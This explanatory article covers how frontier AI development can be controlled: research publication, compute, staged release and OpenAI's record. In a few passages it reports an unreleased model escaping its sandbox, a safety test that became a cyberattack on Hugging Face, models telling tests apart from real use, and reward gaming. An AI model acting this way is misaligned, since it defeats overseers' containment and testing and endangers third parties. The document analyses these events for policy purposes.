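# Means of controlling AI development, and the approach taken by OpenAI

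## The points at which AI development can be controlled

Companies build their most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models in a series of steps, from a research idea to a product in use. Controlling this development means being able to stop one of the steps, slow it down or attach conditions to it. Several groups have some of that power: researchers and managers inside the company, the investors and chip suppliers it depends on, competitors who might agree on common limits, and governments. Their influence depends largely on when they act. For example, a company can pause a training run and resume it a month later, but nobody can recall a model after other people have downloaded it.

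### Frontier models and how companies make them

Most of the argument about control concerns frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing, programming or operating a computer, while older systems did only one. It is a neural network, which consists of a very large number of simple calculating units arranged in layers and joined by connections of different strengths. The numbers that record these strengths are called weights. Software sets them during training by repeatedly adjusting them in response to the model's mistakes. Anyone with a copy of the weights and large enough computers can run the model and alter it.

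Training uses compute, the computing power needed to make or run a model, which engineers count in arithmetical operations (FLOP). The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes a first stage, pre-training, in which developers feed a model enormous quantities of text, images and sound. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The report estimates that building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

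A second stage, post-training, refines the model. One of its main techniques is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training software rewards good results. The software can only reward what the developers managed to score. If the score doesn't capture what they wanted, a model can do well on the test and still not behave as they expected, according to *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine *Exame*.

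### OpenAI

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has at different times published freely, restricted access, paused training and held back a finished model. It began in December 2015 as a non-profit research company. On its founding, OpenAI (2015) promised to work for humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and reported that its funders, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Amazon Web Services, had committed $1 billion. In 2018 it published its principles in a Charter, which covers broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperation. There OpenAI defined its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone, and AGI as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at most economically valuable work. It also said that it expected to publish less in future, and promised to assist a rival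 under certain conditions. The Charter names nobody to enforce these commitments. OpenAI also argued in it that a company has to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to deal with AGI's effects on society, which is hard to reconcile with slowing down.

When OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, an arm that could pay its first investors up to 100 times their stake, it had around 100 employees and described its focus as "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products". By November 2026 it had about 100 million paying ChatGPT customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), which implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users. In the third quarter it took in $10 billion and made an operating loss of $10.9 billion. Investors still valued it at $1.25 trillion, up from $852 billion in March, according to unnamed sources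 cited in Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Its largest competitor is Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded because they doubted that OpenAI was on a path to develop AI safely. Anthropic reported revenue of about $17 billion for the same quarter, though Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* notes that the two firms have calculated revenue differently. OpenAI therefore depends on investors' money while it tries to catch up, and any delay it imposes on itself is costly.

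### From a research idea to copies in other hands

A frontier model starts with a research result, such as a method that lets a model learn more from the same data. The researchers who found it and their employer decide whether to publish it. Once it is published, they can no longer control it, because any competent laboratory can read the method and try it. Secrecy delays its spread, but how long is hard to say, because other researchers may find the same thing and staff who change employers take what they know with them.

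To use the result at scale, the company needs compute and people. Its executives make the decision, but investors, chip makers and the firms that rent out data centres can each refuse to support it. Governments can restrict what those suppliers sell, and Bengio and colleagues call pre-training particularly sensitive to policies on access to computing resources. A supplier that rents out computers can cut a customer off later, whereas one that sells chips gives up most of its control over how the buyer uses them. Control over compute may be weakening, because developers have learned to spread training over several data centres and to transfer abilities between models cheaply, and many projects now depend less on large central facilities.

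Spending at this stage also creates pressure to carry on, because a company that has committed to buying large amounts of compute needs models to sell. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) defended OpenAI's practice of buying "huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" as a route to universal prosperity.

During a training run, normally only the developer can intervene, by halting the run, changing it or deleting the weights. Outsiders may not know that a run is under way. A halted run can be resumed, and OpenAI suspended part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026 before resuming some of it, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Anthropic has postponed the early training of its next model from November 2026 to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to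 improve safety*.

The events of 2026 suggest that AI models can be dangerous during training and testing, before they are released. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI slowed its training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. 刘 writes that in July a safety test of OpenAI's models had turned into an actual cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Once a training run ends, the weights exist as files that someone could steal, and Anthropic is setting up new computing systems partly to prevent this.

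Companies may use a model internally long before the public hears of it. Staff can have it write code, run experiments and help design its successor, with no customers able to object. Bengio and colleagues find that outsiders know little about how companies develop, safeguard and test their most advanced models, and least about those used only internally. Anthropic now plans to wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model in research on future models. Internal use matters more than it used to because some models might never be released to the public, as employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told the news site Axios about their companies' coming models, according to Exame. Withholding a model from customers does not undo any help it has already given in building a stronger one, and Anthropic itself told Axios that keeping a system inside the company does not remove the risks.

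Most frontier companies release their models as a service. Users send requests over the internet to computers that the developer controls, and the model's weights stay on those computers. The developer can filter requests, close accounts or switch the model off, and a government with the legal power can order it to do so. OpenAI used its last chance to exercise control before release when it postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to gain time to meet its safety criteria. In November 2026 it released GPT-6.2 models instead.

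Even when a developer keeps a model's weights private and offers it only as a service, others can copy some of its abilities through distillation, in which they train a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 such examples. Distillation requires an existing teacher, so it cannot advance the frontier by itself, but it does spread abilities to other models. If the developer later withdraws the service, people still have the answers they saved.

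The last stage in the chain comes when others hold copies of a model's weights, either through theft or because the developer published them. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, bring real benefits to research and business, especially for people with few resources. But their developers cannot recall them, and users can more easily remove the safeguards and run the models where nobody monitors them. The remaining options are to pursue individual wrongdoers and to prepare for the harm, for instance by repairing software flaws before attackers find them.

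Each successive stage offers fewer options for control but more knowledge of what the model can do. At the research stage, nobody can say how dangerous the eventual model will be, and by the time there is solid evidence, the weights may be public. Bengio and colleagues describe a version of this problem as an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who risk entrenching useless measures if they act early and leaving society exposed if they wait. Testing before release was supposed to ease the problem, but it has become less reliable because models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

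### Three kinds of control

A developer can restrain itself by choosing not to publish, train or release something. Self-restraint works fast, and the people who exercise it have the best information about the model, which an outside body would need months to gather. But they also have the strongest reasons to go ahead. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated documents in 2025 on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Most such efforts remain voluntary.

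Developers can also agree to observe the same limits, so that none loses its place in the market by being cautious. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed that companies show they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set level of capability, according to *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), an article in the Greek trade outlet InfoCom. They left open how the limits would be enforced and what part governments might play. Lack of enforcement is the usual weakness of agreements between competitors, since each gains by breaking the agreement while the others keep it.

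Finally, rules can come from outside the developers, chiefly from legislatures, regulators and courts. Unlike company policies and voluntary agreements, these rules also bind developers who don't agree to them. But lawmaking is slow compared with training a model, national laws apply only within a country's borders, and regulators depend on developers for much of their information.

Some arrangements fall between these kinds. For example, several leading companies have signed a commitment with President Donald Trump to police their own models. Practices can also move from one kind to another, and a few jurisdictions have begun to require by law what companies did voluntarily.

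### Four questions to ask of any means of control

It helps to ask of any means of control, such as a training pause, a safety committee or a treaty, what it can stop, who can override it, who can check it, and whether it stays in force if rivals do not do the same.

A measure usually applies to only some stages. A limit on chip sales doesn't affect weights that already exist, and a ban on releasing a model doesn't prevent the company from using it internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for stronger risk-assessment requirements that also cover models in internal use, Scripps News reported.

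Overriding depends on who makes the final decision. In his April 2026 principles, Altman wrote that OpenAI would err on the side of caution under uncertainty and relax constraints as evidence came in. He also promised to be open about when, how and why the principles change, but this promise gives nobody outside the company the power to refuse a change.

Outsiders have to take even a sincere measure on trust if they cannot check it. When OpenAI announced its August pause, commenters quoted by 刘 objected that its safety work was a black box to everyone else. Some wondered whether laboratories would learn to cite safety when a training run had gone badly, since outsiders could not tell the difference. Measurements are also hard to check. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, notes that OpenAI has published figures on its models' progress to help establish a common yardstick, but that the figures come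 from the company's internal code and third parties cannot verify them.

Competition is the hardest problem for any company acting alone. OpenAI has presented its own pause as a choice that put it at a competitive disadvantage, made without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. In the week of the August pause, investors were complaining that OpenAI's revenue was growing far more slowly than Anthropic's. If a careful developer slows down and a careless one does not, the frontier still advances, and the careful developer has less influence over its direction. A pause by one company can still be worthwhile because it prevents any harm that company's own models would have caused in the meantime. The attack on Hugging Face in July, for example, came out of one company's tests.

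## Publishing or withholding research

The first decision about a piece of AI research is how much of it to publish. A paper on a new training method lets other laboratories use the method without repeating the original experiments, and find mistakes in the work. Publishing also helps a company hire, because researchers build their reputations on published work and often prefer employers who let them publish. But people who want to misuse the method learn about it at the same time as those who want to guard against misuse.

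A company can describe a result in general terms, explain the full method, or also release code, data and weights. It can also be open about its plans and test results while keeping the technical details secret. The philosopher Nick Bostrom assessed these choices separately in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) and reached different conclusions about them.

### Openness and the race between developers

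Bostrom found the short-term case for openness fairly easy to make. People can copy software and ideas at almost no cost, so sharing them lets more people use them. Over a longer period, companies might invest less in research if rivals could use the results for free. But some incentives would remain, since copying takes time and a company can sell services related to what it gives away. His best guess was that a developer would speed up progress a little by being more open about basic research.

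His main worry was the last stage of a race to build AI far more capable than people. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them end up close to the front. Suppose the leader needs six months to build and test a way of controlling its system. If it is a year ahead, it can stop and do the work. If it is only a month ahead, stopping means giving up the lead, and in a large group of competitors at least one will probably carry on without adequate safeguards. The same problem arises if a safety measure makes a system slower or less capable.

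On the other hand, openness makes it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits of AI. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI. In an interview that Bostrom quotes, he said that if everyone has AI powers, no small set of people can have "AI superpower". Openness also lets outsiders work on safety. Bostrom thought they might help more with safety than with performance, because developers get constant feedback on whether their system works but much less on whether it is safe, and so can more easily fool themselves about safety.

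He favoured sharing safety techniques and being open about a project's goals and governance. He was less sure about disclosing capabilities, because disclosure helps society prepare but may intensify the race, and he had the most doubts about sharing science and source code. One compromise would be to publish while AI is still weak and stop later. However, a company that can stop sharing whenever it likes has not made a credible promise to share the gains from advanced AI, and such a promise was one of the main reasons for openness.

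Bostrom called all of this tentative. His argument against sharing science also depends on secrecy preserving a company's lead. If secrecy preserves that lead for only a few months, the company gives up outside scrutiny and gains little time for safety work.

### Attackers and defenders

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether publishing research that people could misuse causes more misuse than it prevents. They set aside accidents and the general benefits of science, so even a finding that publication increases misuse overall would not settle whether to publish.

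How much attackers gain depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. Publication therefore gives the most help to attackers in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. A scientific insight is most useful to expert groups that nearly discovered it themselves, while code is most useful to less skilled groups and model weights to those that cannot afford to train a model. Defenders gain if they would not otherwise have known about the danger, if a good defence exists, and if they can put it in place widely at a reasonable cost.

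In software security, several factors tend to favour publication. Researchers who find a flaw usually warn the software's maker and later tell the public. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves. Nuclear engineering is close to the opposite case, since a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help people build bunkers to protect themselves from nuclear weapons.

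AI researchers borrowed many of their arguments for openness from software security, but Shevlane and Dafoe think the comparison is misleading. AI imitates things that people do, so its misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, which nobody can patch. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, and people would lose a lot if they stopped relying on it. Software that detects artificial speech might have to monitor calls and would sometimes flag genuine ones, and attackers can train their systems to evade it. The defenders are also often large technology companies with their own AI researchers, who might well have made the discovery without reading about it.

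Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common argument that withholding research is pointless because some other group will soon publish the same thing. They point out that every group can use this excuse, and suggest asking what decision one would want the whole field to make. This is a reasonable test for a shared norm, but a single laboratory can't use it to predict what withholding will achieve if the others ignore the norm.

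They concluded, again tentatively, that publishing AI research would do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research would. They reasoned from general features of the field and did not count cases. Their argument applies to some AI research more than to others. Programmers can patch the flaws found by a method for searching software, so publishing that method should help defenders more than publishing a method for cloning voices, provided that programmers can patch flaws as fast as attackers can find them.

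### The unilateralist's curse

The more laboratories have a dangerous result, the more likely it is that one of them will publish it, even if they all want only what is best for the world. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) compares this with auctions, in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the value of the goods. Similarly, the laboratory that publishes is likely to be the one that most underestimated the harm.

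In their model, each of N agents estimates the value of an action, and each estimate contains a random error. If the action is in fact harmful, each agent has some probability p of wrongly judging it beneficial. The probability that at least one of them makes this mistake and acts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten laboratories have the same dangerous result and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly publishing it, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. With two laboratories, it would be 19%. The result can be published even if no laboratory is selfish or unusually careless.

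The calculation assumes that the laboratories make their mistakes independently. This assumption fails if they rely on the same evidence, consult the same advisers or copy each other's policies, because they will then tend to make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, all ten make the same decision and the chance of publication falls back to 10%. The assumption also fails if they react to one another. A laboratory that learns that nine others have withheld the research may reconsider publishing it, and once one has published, the others have less reason to hold back. Commercial pressure can also change each laboratory's 10% chance of publishing.

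A vote would greatly reduce the danger. If the ten laboratories published only when at least six were in favour, and their errors were independent, the chance of a wrong decision would fall to about 0.015%. But laboratories don't always know who else has the result, and consulting others may give away the secret. Each laboratory can still require a larger apparent benefit before it publishes, without consulting anyone. In one version of the model by Bostrom and colleagues, where the typical error is 1, the best threshold rises from 0.54 with two agents to 1 with four. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* stresses that the curse affects agents who take their own estimates at face value, and isn't a flaw of collective action as such.

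The same arithmetic can also make restraint less likely. If a moratorium needs all ten laboratories to agree and each has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, it will fail about 65% of the time.

The main objection is that mavericks who ignored their peers have often done a lot of good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg raised it themselves, discussing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought it wrong. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* discusses this concession. Bostrom and colleagues replied to the objection that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies discouraged independent action so strongly that a push the other way helped. They suspected that modern scientists, who win prizes for being first, no longer need that push. This is less clear for AI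 companies, which have commercial reasons not to publish.

### A moratorium in biology

In mid-1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to a moratorium on research with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where scientists broadly agreed on the conditions under which the research should go ahead. Stopping experiments goes further than withholding papers, but in both cases any one group can decide to act alone.

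This was workable because the field was small and most of its researchers worked in universities and public institutes. The moratorium was also short and tied to a meeting, and the guidelines allowed work to resume with containment matched to the risk. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines that the scientists it funded had to follow. Paul Berg, one of the organisers, argued in *Nature* in 2008 that such efforts have to start early among publicly funded scientists, because it is too late once corporate researchers dominate a field. Companies already dominate frontier AI, and no public funder has comparable influence over them.

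Biology also has a precedent for restraint in publishing. In the early 2000s, after two studies that some people thought could help with making biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous information and to take outside advice on them. The journals had no legal power to impose this, but biologists relied on them to publish their work, whereas an AI company can put its results on its own website.

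### OpenAI's promises and reasons

In its founding post of December 2015, OpenAI said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. A public debate followed over whether this openness was wise. Krakovna (2016) noted in *Clopen AI* that people working on AI safety disagreed about it, and that many feared concentrating the power to create AGI in a few hands.

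Inside the company, the plan was already more limited. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, wrote to Musk and the other leaders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, because an unscrupulous group with a lot of hardware could use shared work to build an unsafe system. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, to help with recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI's leaders had therefore planned from the start for the kind of reversible openness that Bostrom thought could not serve as a commitment. OpenAI made the emails public in March 2024, after Musk had sued it for abandoning its mission.

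OpenAI made the change public in its 2018 Charter, attributing the expected drop in its publishing to safety and security concerns without mentioning competition. It added that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. In 2019, it cited possible misuse when it delayed the release of the full GPT-2 language model.

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it also gave a commercial reason for withholding research. The technical report contained the model's test results but left out its size, architecture, hardware, compute, training data and training method. OpenAI cited both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models, but did not say which details it withheld for which reason. Sutskever told *The Verge* that competition was the more important reason, though he expected this to change.

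The safety and competitive reasons for withholding research are hard to separate because they often apply to the same information. A description of how OpenAI trained GPT-4 would have helped a careless developer to build a dangerous model and an ordinary competitor to win customers. The influence of safety on OpenAI's decisions is easier to judge from how it handles information that would help competitors or embarrass the company but would be of little use to an attacker.

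### What the Transparency Index measures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers mostly at American universities, scores AI companies on 100 questions about what they disclose, including how much energy they used in training, how they pay the people who produce data for them, and in which countries people use their models. In the December 2025 edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI scored 35 out of 100, down from 49 in 2024, while the average fell from 58 to about 41. Of the six companies that appear in all three editions, OpenAI ranked second in 2023 and second to last in 2025.

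Part of the decline is due to changes in the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team updated its questions and set stricter standards for several of them, so the 2024 and 2025 scores are not directly comparable. The 2024 average had risen partly because companies could submit new information to the index.

Comparisons between companies in the same year avoid this problem. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed enough to score on every question on which OpenAI scored, except those about rewards for people who report faults and the policy on keeping and deleting data. It also scored on questions where OpenAI did not. Wan and colleagues found that companies that write their own reports for the index tend to score considerably higher. Anthropic disclosed more even though the index team had to compile its report, while OpenAI wrote its own, on its o3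 model, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Since Anthropic has similar models and similar safety worries, safety is unlikely to explain everything OpenAI withholds. IBM's score of 95 is weaker evidence, since IBM sells mainly to businesses and does not compete at the frontier.

Across the 13 companies, the least information was available on training data, training compute, how people use the models and how that use affects the economy. Developers could defend secrecy about data and compute on safety grounds, though competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits also give them reasons for it. Figures on a model's users or economic effects seem much less likely to help anyone build a dangerous system. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure in many of these areas, and suggest considering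 whether governments should intervene.

### Economic research

Some of OpenAI's own economists came to believe that the company did not want to publish unwelcome findings. Four unnamed people told WIRED that it had become more guarded about research on the harm AI could do to the economy, according to an excerpt in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. They said this had contributed to at least two departures from the economic research team. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports that one of those who left was Tom Cunningham, who now works at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangers to the public.

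OpenAI answered that it had only expanded the team's scope. But Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, had already complained when he left in October 2024 that it had become hard to publish on all the topics important to him, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. The WIRED account relies largely on anonymous sources, and outsiders who have not seen the unpublished studies cannot tell whether managers withheld them because they were weak or because they were inconvenient. If the account is right, the motive was to protect OpenAI's reputation rather than to prevent misuse, since estimates of job losses would not help an attacker.

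OpenAI has since published some unflattering economic findings. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) noted that an OpenAI report showed no correlation between firms' use of AI and their revenue per employee. Another graph showed that total use within businesses had stopped growing between October and December 2025. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, highlighted a different finding from the report, that employees early in their careers used AI the most. A company can influence what the public learns by choosing which results to promote, without suppressing any.

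### Mathematical results from an unreleased model

In mathematics, OpenAI has been much more willing to publish its models' results than to explain how they were achieved. In July 2025 it announced that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42 points on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* pointed out that OpenAI did not reveal how the model differed from earlier ones or what each solution had cost. That October Kevin Weil, then a vice-president, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but it had found solutions that already existed, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.

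When OpenAI shared an internal model's attempts at ten research problems in February 2026, it acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Yet in September it announced that an unreleased model had resolved more than 100 open problems, but did not say which ones. Some mathematicians complained that they could not verify claims without proofs, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

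The proofs followed on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. They came from an evaluation in which it had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI also published estimates of the compute used and, for ten of the groups, shortened summaries of the model's reasoning, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results also had versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof.

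The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Such quick corrections are the best argument for publishing. Outsiders had been unable to examine the work for weeks, and the company was correcting it publicly within a day of releasing it.

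OpenAI had consulted a panel of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. It had helped create the panel, which it describes as independent. The panel urged AI companies to publish results promptly, to disclose the model, prompts and compute behind them, and not to use them as marketing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI disclosed the compute but withheld the prompts and the model's name, so other mathematicians can check the proofs but cannot repeat the experiment. They also cannot calculate a success rate by comparing 722 manuscripts with 4,000 problems, because several manuscripts may concern one problem and OpenAI published only those it considered significant.

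OpenAI may have good safety reasons for not releasing the model, and says it is working on releasing it responsibly, but those reasons would hardly explain why it withheld the model's name. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) suggested that releasing the results could also help OpenAI commercially, by proving research-level ability before its planned stock-market launch, and might distract from a dispute over its claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Two mathematicians had accused the company of using their data and ideas, which it denies. The article offers no direct evidence of either motive. It also quotes a senior mathematician who found one of the papers so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Checking hundreds of such papers takes experts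 a lot of time, and OpenAI has offered to fund workshops and conferences where they can do some of it.

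## Releasing models in stages and restricting access

A company that has finished a model can keep it for its own staff, let customers use it over the internet, or publish the weights for anyone to download. It can also start with one option and move to another as it learns more. This choice usually matters more than whether to publish a paper, because people who download the weights get a finished model, which they would have to build themselves if they had only the paper.

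### From internal use to downloadable weights

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. One of them, staged access, is a schedule for moving between the others. The other five differ in what the developer can still do once other people have the model.

| Access | What outsiders get | What the developer can still do |
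|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only published results | Change, lock away or delete the model |
| Hosted | Answers through the developer's own website or app | Refuse requests, log them, suspend accounts, withdraw the model |
| Cloud service or API | Answers that customers can build into their own software | The same, though it may not know who its customers' users are |
| Downloadable | The weights | Set licence terms and publish newer versions |
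| Fully open | The weights, along with code and data | Publish newer versions |

An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send requests directly to the model. A developer loses the most control when it moves from offering an API to letting people download the model's weights, because nobody can recall weights that other people have copied.

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, recommended that developers offer dangerous models through "structured access", which means letting people use a model through a service the developer controls, without handing over the weights. The developer has to restrict what people do with the model and stop them from getting round the restrictions by altering or reverse engineering it. Both are easier if the model runs on the developer's computers. Shevlane pointed out that software is a tool as well as information, and that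 people can use a tool without owning it. Much of the debate on openness had treated AI as information, which a laboratory either shares or keeps secret.

Developers train models to decline certain requests, and they also run classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Anyone who downloads the weights gets only the trained refusals, not the classifiers, and can remove those refusals with further training. Developers who check their logs can catch some of the misuse that both methods miss, because a person trying to trick a model into helping often needs many attempts. They can then suspend the account, but the user can open another unless the developer checks who its customers are, which is one reason companies have begun to do so.

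OpenAI also uses stages before any customer has access to a model. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes moving a model from research in sealed environments to practical use by employees and then to release, with a safety review before each step.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI first tried staged release with GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several coherent paragraphs. In February 2019 it published the smallest of the four versions it had trained, which had 124 million weights. It released the 355 million version in May, the 774 million version in August and the 1.5 billion version in November. Larger versions generally wrote more reliably, and OpenAI worried that people would use them to produce fake news, impersonate others in emails and flood social media with abuse.

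According to OpenAI's report on the release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the nine months were meant to give the company time to study each version before publishing a bigger one, other researchers time to work on countermeasures, and the public time to become a little less trusting of written text. OpenAI gave four outside groups early access under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the model's text, the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use it, the University of Texas studied how well software could detect it, and the University of Oregon studied its biases.

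At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain had the three largest versions of GPT-2 each continue a *New York Times* article, then picked the most readable results. Readers found the 355-million-parameter version's text credible about 66% of the time, compared with around 75% for the two larger versions, which was statistically similar to the real articles. In a follow-up without hand-picking, credibility differed less between the two largest versions than between the 355-million and 774-million versions. Many readers noticed factual errors but explained them away because the story sounded plausible.

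The Middlebury researchers trained copies of GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing and found that the copies could produce text consistent with each ideology. The training also made the text much harder for an existing detector to recognise as machine-written. However, the detector almost never flagged human writing, so even a few flagged posts from one network would be good grounds for suspicion.

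OpenAI's best detector recognised text from the largest version of GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy, on a test in which half the samples were machine-written. Its flags would have been less reliable online, where people wrote most of the text in 2019. If one article in a hundred had come from GPT-2, and the detector had the same error rate on human and machine text, it would have flagged about five genuine articles for every fake one it caught.

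To look for misuse, OpenAI watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It found people talking about misusing GPT-2 but no clear sign of anyone doing it. They showed little technical understanding, and OpenAI thought that press coverage of its announcement had given them the idea. The talk had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and her colleagues acknowledged that this monitoring would probably miss a government or a sophisticated criminal group, and several governments had experimented with the model.

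Meanwhile, Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, replicated GPT-2 and planned to publish the result, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Students at Brown University did publish a similar model, partly to show that it was possible, so Leahy's restraint did not keep such a model from coming out, much as the unilateralist's curse predicts. By November, OpenAI accepted that secrecy no longer protected anyone, since it had described its method and motivated people could reproduce the results.

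Many machine-learning researchers had complained from the start that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI partly conceded the point about danger, writing that threats from less skilled groups were "not as immediate as we previously thought". But it insisted that the lack of visible misuse did not rule out misuse by skilled groups or in the future. It also defended the delay, saying it allowed time for analysis.

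The critics look mostly right about GPT-2 itself. From August anyone could download a version whose writing readers found about as credible as the largest version's, and OpenAI still saw no significant misuse over the next few months. This suggests that the delay prevented little immediate harm. But OpenAI could not have known this in February, and the public lost fairly little by waiting nine months for a text generator. Other developers, including the Allen Institute for AI, took similar precautions with their own models. The method also had a flaw that matters more for dangerous models. OpenAI could not recall a version once people had downloaded it, so if the August version had turned out to be harmful, OpenAI could only have refused to publish the next one.

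### GPT-3 behind a paid interface

OpenAI kept GPT-3's 175 billion weights private. In June 2020 it began offering the model through a paid API to customers it selected from a waiting list. The API let OpenAI see how customers used the model and end their access, which it said it would do for uses such as harassment and spam. It dropped the waiting list in November 2021, after observing how people had used the service.

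OpenAI gave commercial and practical reasons as well as safety ones. Selling access would pay for research, and few organisations could have afforded to run such a large model themselves. It is hard to tell how much safety contributed to the decision, as with the details OpenAI later withheld about GPT-4, because a company that wanted only to make money would have done much the same. In September 2020 OpenAI licensed GPT-3 exclusively to Microsoft, its largest investor, giving Microsoft much deeper access than the customers on the list.

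Paid access became the usual way to release the strongest models. In 2023 Solaiman found that large companies tended to keep their powerful systems closed, and that most open releases came from organisations founded on the principle of openness.

### Testing gpt-oss before publishing its weights

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* justified the release partly on political grounds. OpenAI argued that the country that produces the most widely adopted models shapes the standards others follow, and it wanted people to build on American ones. It also wanted developers to be free to adapt the models to their own purposes.

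That freedom makes ordinary safety tests inadequate, because they measure the model as the developer trained it, with its refusals intact. OpenAI therefore tried to find out what gpt-oss could do after a capable attacker had retrained it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) calls such retraining malicious fine-tuning. The researchers used reinforcement learning to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in two areas. For biology, they gave it a web browser and tasks related to creating biological threats. For cybersecurity, they had it work on capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system. They did not release the retrained models.

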